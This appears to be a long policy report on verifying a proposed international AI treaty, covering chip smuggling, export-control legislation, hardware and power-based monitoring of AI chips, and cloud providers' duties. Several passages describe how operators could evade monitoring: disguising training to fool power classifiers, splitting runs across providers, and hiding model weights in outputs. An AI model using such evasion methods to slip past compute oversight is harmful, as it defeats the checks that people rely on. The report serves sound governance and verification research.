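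The House passed its own defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), so leaders of the two chambers had to negotiate a common text. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, Scott agreed to attach all three bills.

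As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congressional leaders were expected to release the final defence bill within days, and its tracking provisions may differ from the committee's version. The bill will probably pass, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to write the rules, and if the final bill keeps the one-year deadline, exporters might not have to comply until late 2027.

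### What chipmakers say about tracking

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's engineers apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had said they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him summarizing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

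Foster supports the bill and is describing private conversations from memory, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. NVIDIA's later actions make it more credible. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their GPUs across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, it made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed did.

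Fleet Intelligence uses server reports and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is far more than in any laboratory test, so it is hard to call the basic technique untested, but it is still well under 1 percent of the world's AI chips. NVIDIA's new tracking requirement leaves out American owners and can't cover chips that smugglers have already moved.

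*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to back up the software with physical checks. The company is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The requirement is less than a week old, so it is not yet known how well any of these measures detect smuggling.

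The industry has a stronger case on security. NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Hackers could also use a hidden way to control a chip. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown feature could do great damage if the data centre served hospitals or banks.

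That argument applies much less to a program that owners knowingly install and that only reports location. A location report can reveal where a company keeps its most valuable equipment, but it doesn't let anyone disable the chips. Foster's next proposal, a bill planned for 2027, comes closer to what NVIDIA fears because advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. The November agreement also allows remote deactivation, so the security objection applies to it in full.

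### Which lessons apply to an international register

The smuggling estimates are a poor forecast of how many chips would go missing under a treaty. Most buyers of smuggled chips probably want them for ordinary commercial AI and use smugglers because they can't buy the chips legally. Smuggling grew after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in the following three months. MIRI's agreement would let Chinese companies own chips under monitoring, so most of these buyers would have little reason to pay a smuggler's premium. There would be fewer buyers left, but they would be more dangerous because they would be trying to avoid monitoring.

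Dealers in China can advertise restricted chips online because selling them breaks no Chinese law. A treaty that included China would oblige its government to shut these dealers down and would give inspectors access to buyers whom American officials can't question today. But researchers have been able to estimate the trade from marketplace listings, interviews with dealers and Chinese import records partly because nobody in China had much reason to hide it, and some of that evidence would disappear under a treaty.

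Chips already smuggled into China would be an immediate problem for the register. Epoch's central estimate is that China has about 660,000 H100-equivalents listed under the wrong owner or country in American sales records. Their present owners would have to declare them on day 1 of MIRI's timetable, and some would fear American sanctions if they did. Owners would probably declare more chips if offered an amnesty for declaring on time than if threatened with punishment. Scher and colleagues also want governments to map smuggling routes before an agreement takes effect, which would show inspectors where to look.

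Location verification would be less useful for MIRI's purposes than for export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", and the time a chip takes to reply to a signal can often show that. Article V requires inspectors to know which building a chip is in and what it is connected to. Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres, a range that could include every data centre in a large city. Timing can't distinguish 24 chips in one room from two unconnected sets of 12 in different parts of a city, although the treaty treats them differently. It could still confirm that chips had not left the region of their declared facility, which would save inspectors some visits.

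A treaty would also need a different operator for the system. NVIDIA, an American company, runs Fleet Intelligence and can make it a condition of sale. China would be unlikely to accept location reports that passed only through an American company's servers, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's. Each side would need its own trusted servers, or a shared network that both could inspect, and every chipmaker would have to support it.

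The lessons from inspections apply more directly. Inspectors need the right to arrive unannounced, open every box, and test working machines instead of reading labels. They also need purchase records from someone other than the owner, because NVIDIA's sales revealed the gap at Megaspeed. MIRI's agreement provides for access and sales records, and it requires 14 days' notice before chips move, which would make unexplained boxes easier to challenge.

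The enforcement record contains almost no evidence about small owners. Authorities discovered the known cases because the purchases were enormous, and even then it took them months. A university with 40 chips that it bought legally and never moved would not appear in any smuggling investigation. No export control has tested whether such owners would report their chips, or whether inspectors could find unreported ones.

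## How chip use could be checked and whether chips could stay where they are

In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues write that governments might not need to centralise AI chips if they could reliably monitor them another way. The researchers think current chips are too insecure for that, but they expect more secure ones within years.

Scher and colleagues base their timetable on a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report covers three levels of threat: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The covert case fits a treaty best, because it assumes a capable state that may try to break the mechanisms but would face serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues cite the report's estimate that mechanisms that could withstand such a state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. In November 2025 they knew of no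 significant progress since the report appeared, so they counted the two to five years from then.

The mechanisms would then have to be built into new chips or added to old ones. Aarne and colleagues estimated that secure new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues think that retrofitting old chips could take only one to two years if governments are already tracking them. On these estimates, governments could start monitoring most chips remotely sometime between late 2028 and late 2032 with retrofits, or between late 2031 and late 2034 without them.

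Most of the tools researchers have built since then measure chips from the outside. In 2026 several small teams showed they could usually tell training from other work by a chip's electricity use. Secure chips that could report on themselves to a rival government have been designed but not built.

### What inspectors need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of checking chip use into declared and undeclared work. Inspectors must confirm that declared work was what the operator claimed and that it followed the rules. They must also confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which it calls layers.

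| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed evidence of what a chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
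| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence work | One country can do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues conclude that operators could probably get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially. The other three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. The paper's scope is narrower than that of MIRI's proposal. It covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run at MIRI's Strict Threshold in little more than a day.

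### Limiting the connections between chips

Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its parameters at every step, or about once a second in a large run. Each exchange is comparable in size to the model.

Answering chatbot users takes far less bandwidth than training a model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that each word fragment is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead. A 25-gigabit link could carry roughly 15 million fragments a second, but would need 45 seconds to carry one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. Groups of chips with only slow links between them could serve many customers, but in an ordinary training run they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

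The largest models don't fit on one chip, so inference also needs fast connections within a small group of chips, known as a pod. A workable rule would allow fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to limit connections outside an authorised pod to one gigabyte (eight gigabits) a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting the direction of traffic as well. In inference, data passes forward through a model's layers, while training also sends corrections backwards. Networking equipment that allowed only forward traffic would block ordinary training, but it would probably need a custom design.

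Inspectors would need access to the cables and switches when the operator installed them, and seals or cameras afterwards. They would learn how the site's network is arranged but nothing about the models or customers' data, so this is one of the least intrusive methods. Slow links would also prevent training rather than just detect it. But they would rule out training that the treaty permits too, so approved runs would need separate facilities.

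The method becomes less reliable as researchers find ways to train with less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Article VIII would ban further research of this kind, but the existing methods are public.

### Reading power and network patterns

In each training step, a chip runs the model on some examples, works backwards through the layers to find the errors, and then updates the parameters. Inference involves only the first of these phases. The other two change how much electricity the chip draws and when, so inspectors can look for training without seeing any code.

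In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads. They used these readings to build a classifier that recognises AI training. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip were consistently more than 90 percent accurate on other data-centre chips, but those trained on consumer cards often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. The method depends on hardware that stops owners from falsifying the readings.

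An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the chip running 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent.

Both teams had to show their programs examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors need not anticipate every disguise. Over 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method found every hidden training episode it was scored on, typically within three seconds. However, it depends on the original recording. Inspectors will notice if they leave out a permitted activity, because the monitor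 will raise constant alarms, but if the owner corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss training without warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

Installing probes on every chip would be a large job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter for the whole building would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. They developed a method to follow this rhythm as it drifts and tested it on simulated data.

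| Experiment | What it measured | Hardware | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current, about 200,000 times a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
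| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, 20 times a second | Simulation only | At least 96% detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

These are good results for such a young field, but none of these experiments measured more than eight real chips at once. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large run needs many chips, inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips triggered alarms together, but this would also need testing.

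The building-wide meter could miss a forbidden training run at a large site. The best disguise in the simulation hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, though in small tests it took 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. Even with that extra computation, a site with 100,000 H100s could finish the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run in five to ten hours, while the 87 percent detection rate assumes a full day of observation. The simulation also gave the main job 90 percent of the AI workload's power and treated smaller training runs as normal background. Yet 10,000 H100s, one-tenth of such a site, could complete the forbidden run in 28 hours.

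A site's power use also gives a rough measure of how much computation it has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have been done for a given power record, whatever kind of work it was. Inspectors could compare this limit with the work the operator declared.

Network traffic is weaker evidence of how chips are being used. MIRI rates monitoring the traffic inside servers as medium feasibility and estimates it could be ready in under a year. But training and inference both split work between neighbouring chips, so this monitoring may not distinguish the two. MIRI rates counting the chips used for a job as low feasibility, because a government that controls a whole site can make one big job look like many small ones.

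Power readings contain no code or text, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. A probe on each chip could therefore expose trade secrets, while a slow meter for the whole building would reveal much less. Probes also require physical access and probably continuous supervision on site, so inspectors could not leave and rely on probes alone.

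### Declaring work and rerunning a sample

Inspectors could also ask the operator what the chips did and test the answer. For a training run, the developer would keep the code, the data and occasional snapshots of the model. Inspectors would pick a random stretch between two snapshots, rerun it on a computer that both sides trust, and check that it produces the second snapshot. Ansari says this kind of proof still needs research.

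To let inspectors check inference, the operator would record each request and the model's answer. The inspectors would then run a sample of the requests through the declared model. Even if the operator is honest, the results may not match exactly, because rounding can produce slightly different numbers. *DiFR* (2025) therefore uses a statistical test of whether harmless rounding could explain the gap between the recorded answers and the ones expected from the model. A larger gap suggests that the operator used another model, less precise numbers or different settings.

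In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar check to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. They tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and found that it could give strong protection at little extra cost. Frontier models are much larger, so the cost and accuracy of checking them remain uncertain.

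As with spot checks of serial numbers, inspectors can use a small sample. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But inspectors also need to know that the operator's records are complete.

For this purpose, Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that all data entering or leaving the site would pass through. It would calculate a hash of each piece of data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. If they later asked about one, the operator would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. Operators could fit the gateway to existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Nobody has built one yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

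The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work. That may be enough for countries worried about a rival's commercial or military advantage. The gap is serious for MIRI, whose main fear is that a superintelligent system would be dangerous as soon as someone ran it.

Rerunning exposes more information than the other methods, because the trusted computer has to process the actual code, models and customer requests. The inspectors might see only whether the results matched, but both governments would still need to trust the computer with some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

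Inspectors might still need to monitor how existing AI models are used. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A power meter would record inference whether a model was doing that research or ordinary work, so inspectors trying to stop existing models from improving AI methods would have to examine what users asked the models to do.

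### Reports from a secure part of the chip

Attestation means a chip produces signed evidence about itself. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries NVIDIA's signature. It can then send a signed report of what it is running. A remote inspector checks the report's signature and compares its contents with a list of approved software. The H100 also has counters for operations and memory use, which engineers could adapt to record how much computation a chip has done.

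This could eventually give inspectors more information than any external sensor, without a visit. It could also expose very little, since a chip could confirm that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without revealing the model. But commercial chip security is meant to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company's software. CNAS notes that it is not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and under a treaty that attacker might be the chip's owner or host government. According to Ansari, the H100's protections also did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA planned to add this in a later generation.

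*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a stronger design. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip and check its instructions and data, and a tamper-proof enclosure would protect both. The second processor could use published designs that each government's engineers could examine. The developers of the overall design are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to have weaker security.

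Inspectors would also need to trust the factory, which is difficult for the reasons Ilhan and colleagues give. External sensors can be simpler, and each side can build its own.

### Licences that expire unless someone renews them

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes mechanisms that make AI work visible from those that enforce a rule. A licence mainly enforces a rule. The chip creates a random number, and the authority returns a signed permission that contains it. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computation. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops or slows sharply.

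A company could introduce a firmware version relatively quickly, because it would use security hardware that chips already have. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure design, with thousands of small circuits across the chip that each check for permission separately. Ansari's figures for this design are 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million transistors in total, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for protection against physical attack.

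A licence doesn't show what a chip is being used for, and renewing it need not expose any code or data. Licences therefore couldn't replace inspection, but they could support it, because the authority could refuse renewal until inspectors had finished their checks. They would help most with stolen or smuggled chips, which would stop working when their allowance ran out. In another proposal Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s would then do the work of 100, so a forbidden run would take about four months instead of about a day.

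The political objection is at least as serious as the technical one. Whoever signs the licences can shut down another country's data centres by not renewing its licences. Several governments could share that power, but if each had to approve every renewal, any one of them could stop the chips. If renewal needed only a majority, a country's chips could be shut down because most of the other governments voted against it.

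### How close the methods are to use

Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some received more than one rating because their simple and secure versions differ.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, attestation with commercial features, external limits on networks |
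| Needs research | Counting computation on the chip, proof of training, secure attestation, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments sign, network limits built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari recommends making tampering evident instead of trying to make it impossible. A state laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the damage by examining a sample. This standard suits a treaty better than it suits export controls, because a treaty would give inspectors access to the chips.

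The ratings date from April 2026 and already need some revision. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion or published error rates for detecting training from its power use. Researchers have since started to do both in the experiments described above.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the medium term. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. One workable scheme would combine simple verification devices in each data centre with a separate facility, trusted by both sides,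 that could analyse confidential data.

The agreement between these assessments is weaker than it looks because some of the same people contributed to several of them. Scher and Aarne are among the Oxford-led report's 27 contributors, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker and colleagues' paper, and Baker and Kulp each co-wrote one of the 2026 experiments. The serious effort has also not clearly begun, since each of those experiments was run by one to three people. Useful next steps would be a test on a real cluster of several thousand chips and an attempt by a well-funded team to evade detection.

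### Gathering chips now or securing them later

| | Gather and inspect now | Rely on secure hardware later |
|---|---|---|
| When it could work | Within months at the largest sites | Roughly 2028 to 2034 |
| Main costs | Inspectors, secure buildings, moving small clusters | Developing, retrofitting or replacing chips |
| Intrusion | Foreign staff and cameras in private data centres | Fewer visits, but chips that report to outsiders or obey them |
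| Existing chips | Covered if governments find them | Outside the system until retrofitted or worn out |

The strongest argument for gathering chips is speed, since MIRI says countries could begin inspections almost immediately with current technology. There are also precedents for continuous monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two permanent inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals.

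Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so the number of inspectors needed depends on the number of sites. If the world had 1,800 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, as in the illustrative distribution used earlier, keeping one on duty at each would require 9,000 inspectors. Monitoring another 110,000 smaller clusters where they are would require 550,000 more. Governments could not hire that many, so they would have to move the small clusters, raise the limit or find a way to monitor without people.

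Older chips are the main obstacle to relying on secure hardware. Under the treaty's production cap, secure chips would mostly replace existing ones as they wore out. Article VIII's limits on chip research do not mention security, so engineers could presumably keep working on security mechanisms.

Shutting down an inspected site requires no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitoring leaves doubts, the authorities can cut the power to the whole building from a single point. Both authors therefore expect control of declared sites to remain feasible even if the thresholds fall. Cutting the power would also stop the chatbots and other services running there.

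MIRI's claim that consolidating chips is the only feasible option is too broad for large sites, and its own agreement would let most of those sites keep their chips where they are. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's includes consolidation. Chips would have to move mainly because MIRI sets its limit very low, at 16 H100-equivalents. If the limit were 10,000 H100-equivalents, most owners above it could keep their chips in place, monitored by inspectors, cameras and power meters.

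For the university department with 40 H100s, the evidence supports moving the chips for now. A probe on its five servers might detect training within seconds, but somebody would have to make sure that nobody disconnected the probe or moved the servers. A sealed cabinet with its own sensors and a secure connection to the inspectors could do this, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. If engineers succeed, the department could ask for its chips back.

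## What cloud providers would have to do

Five American hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI chips and rent many of them to other companies, so most of the monitoring in MIRI's plan would take place in their data centres. Article VII of both treaty texts, "Chip Use Verification", sets out how this monitoring would work. Like Article V, it binds governments, which would impose duties on companies through national laws.

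### The duties in Article VII

Governments must accept continuous on-site verification of "total chip usage" at every declared site, so a provider would have to account for idle chips as well as busy ones. It could also have to:

- admit inspectors and let them install tamper-proof cameras;
- allow measurements of the site's power, heat and network traffic;
- accept monitoring features on its chips, including features added to old ones;
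- declare what the chips are doing and let inspectors have a sample of that work rerun;
- limit the connections between chips, their speed or the precision of their arithmetic;
- switch off any chips whose use the agency can't verify, and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The agency would choose the methods, so a site might not face all of them. The rule on switching off is the harshest because even a provider that has done nothing wrong would have to shut down its chips if the available methods can't show what they are doing. Article VII gives no notice period, and only governments can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. Cloud contracts would need to allow for a sudden loss of service, and customers such as hospitals would want a second site ready to take over.

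Under the September draft, the operator would switch off the chips. Scher and colleagues added remote deactivation in November 2025, which would let the Executive Council disable chips itself. The United States could use its veto to protect an American provider, and China could do the same for a Chinese one, but a provider in France or Malaysia would have no such protection.

Limits on how chips operate would reduce what a provider can sell. Slow links between chips would rule out approved training as well as forbidden runs. A cap on arithmetic speed would also affect training more than inference, because chatbots produce text one fragment at a time, which often depends more on a chip's memory speed than on its arithmetic speed. Article VII also allows a cap on memory speed, which would slow chatbots more than a cap on arithmetic would.

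Limits on numerical precision are meant to separate AI from other work. Most AI uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64. A weather service could keep working on chips restricted to 64-bit arithmetic, but training a model on them would be much slower. An H100, for example, is about 15 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

### One data centre before and after

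In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider runs a campus with 100,000 H100 chips and several halls of ordinary servers. One AI developer rents 50,000 of the chips to train new models. Another 40,000 run chatbots and other finished models, and the provider rents out the last 10,000 by the hour to universities, drug companies and start-ups.

| Work at the site | Under the November agreement |
|---|---|
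| Web hosting, databases and other ordinary computing | Continues, since Article VII covers AI chips |
| Running models trained before the agreement | Continues under monitoring |
| Non-AI work on AI chips, such as weather forecasts | Continues if inspectors can tell it from training |
| Training or fine-tuning up to 10^22 FLOP | Continues without approval |
| Training up to 10^24 FLOP, or post-training up to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring |
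| Training above those limits | Ends, unless the agency grants an exception |
| Research on more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI | Monitored or banned, depending on how the agency classes it |

Chatbot users would notice little change at first, and most businesses that adapt an existing model to their own documents could continue to do so. 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is far more text than an ordinary company has.

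A developer leasing 50,000 chips would lose most of the value of its lease, because it could still run its existing models on them but could not train new ones.

Medium-sized training runs would continue with much more paperwork. The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website calls for all the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all the training data. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model, refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Neither draft specifies whether the customer, who has the code, or the provider, who has the machines, would prepare the report on a run, so national laws would have to settle that.

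Small experiments could be a bigger problem for the provider. Article VIII forbids governments from assisting banned research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips for it. A national law that copied this wording could make a cloud company responsible for a customer's experiment even if the experiment was too small to need approval. The provider's bill would show how many chips the customer used but not what the experiment was testing.

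The campus would also need cameras, seals, meters and the physical security that Appendix D requires. If the agency required slow links, the provider would have to rewire the halls used for inference and keep a separate hall with fast links for approved training.

### Ordinary servers in the same building

Article V would bar housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this rule to one in the START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors would not confuse the missiles with space rockets.

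In a data centre, ordinary servers can hide what the AI chips are doing. A meter on the whole building records the power used by databases and web servers together with any regular pattern in power use from AI training, and network traffic is mixed in the same way. Inspectors who enter a shared hall may also walk past machines holding the data of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

But AI services also depend on ordinary processors. Each AI server contains some to prepare data for the chips, which is presumably why the rule exempts "ancillary" hardware. AI companies also rent ordinary processors on a huge scale. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is leasing the capacity for work that runs on them. The drafts don't specify whether such processors would count as ancillary if they were housed beside the AI chips they supported.

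MIRI would tolerate sites that house both AI chips and other hardware, since Scher and colleagues call separating the two "not strictly necessary". A sensible compromise would be to put the AI chips in their own halls, with separate power feeds and network connections. Inspectors could then measure those halls alone, and the provider would not need a second campus.

### What providers can already see

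Cloud providers would find it difficult to declare workloads because their customers choose the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers still know enough to help enforce rules on AI. They could secure the hardware and the models on it, keep records of who used how much computing, check what customers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules. Governments already use airlines to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks to keep records and help stop illegal payments.

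Providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the machines. Heim and colleagues conclude that this information is probably enough to develop methods for distinguishing large-scale training from inference and for measuring the computation a job used. It can't show what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. To check this, a provider would need the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more research.

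Scher and colleagues recommend arrangements of this kind as a step governments could take now, but Article VII would require much more of providers. Heim and colleagues want to cover only customers who could develop or run frontier AI, whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Two eight-chip servers would reach MIRI's Monitored Threshold in about a week, so providers would have to keep track of far more customers.

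A treaty would also rely less on trusting providers. Under Heim and colleagues' plan, the provider mostly keeps its own records and hands them over when legally required. An American regulator might accept that from Microsoft or Google, but China would not, particularly when the provider also develops AI. Heim and colleagues already insist that a company must not escape the rules by calling its training internal use. Under Article VII, inspectors would check whether the provider's records are accurate.

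A provider that kept honest records would still miss a customer who spread training across several providers. A developer could train a model to just under 10^22 FLOP with one company, then copy it to another and continue. With 1,000 H100s, each stage would take less than three hours, and about 100 stages would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. To catch this, providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share records, or the agency would have to combine the records itself.

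### Customer identity and remote access in American law

In January 2024, under Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The rule didn't cover domestic customers, and Heim and colleagues recommended adding those with the largest computing jobs.

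The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Part of the rule's legal basis remained, because an order Trump signed in January 2021 also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. But the duty to report AI training, which is the part closest to MIRI's plan, came from the 2023 order.

Congress has since concentrated on foreign companies that rent chips they can't buy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses renting advanced chips to these companies. American export law covered shipping a chip but generally not using it remotely from another country.

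| Measure | What it does | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identity rule | Providers verify foreign customers and report large training runs | Unfinished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026; awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
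| BIS rule on remote access | Requires a licence for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The House approved the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would let BIS decide which chips, countries and uses to control, but would not restrict anything by itself. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said the Senate version would close a gap in BIS's authority, because BIS could not require a licence for training a model on rented American chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill is not among the three chip measures that Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill in December.

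The Cloud Security Act would require less of providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it to stop China from "simply renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to report suspicious use to the Commerce Department. A provider could therefore choose not to report a profitable customer.

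BIS acted in November without waiting for either bill. Its licensing rule for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries also covers later transfers of the chips, including transfers after a site changes how it uses them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest. The firm also says that some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute.

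To comply, a provider has to know where each customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so in practice the rule brings back identity checks for one group of customers. Providers could use the same staff and records under a treaty. The November agreement would let companies from non-member countries rent chips from members under monitoring, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could ban such rentals if necessary. Providers would have to identify their customers under either policy.

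American law offers much less help with monitoring domestic customers or what the chips compute. The two bills and the November rule cover only foreign access. None of them would apply to a Californian start-up that rents 5,000 H100s to train a model, although MIRI's proposal would stop the training run once it passed 10^24 FLOP.

The large providers do not appear to have taken public positions on Article VII, and they have had little reason to comment on a treaty that no government has proposed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for know-your-customer checks on the use of powerful AI, so at least one large provider has accepted the principle of identifying customers. Accepting foreign inspectors or a cap on training would be a much larger concession.

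### Confidential data and secret sites

Article VII would bring foreign officials and new monitoring equipment into buildings that the United States is trying to protect from foreign governments. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that American data centres attract foreign adversaries because they hold concentrated sensitive data, contain controlled chips and depend on control systems that attackers could manipulate. An inspector with access to the power and cooling equipment would see some of those control systems.

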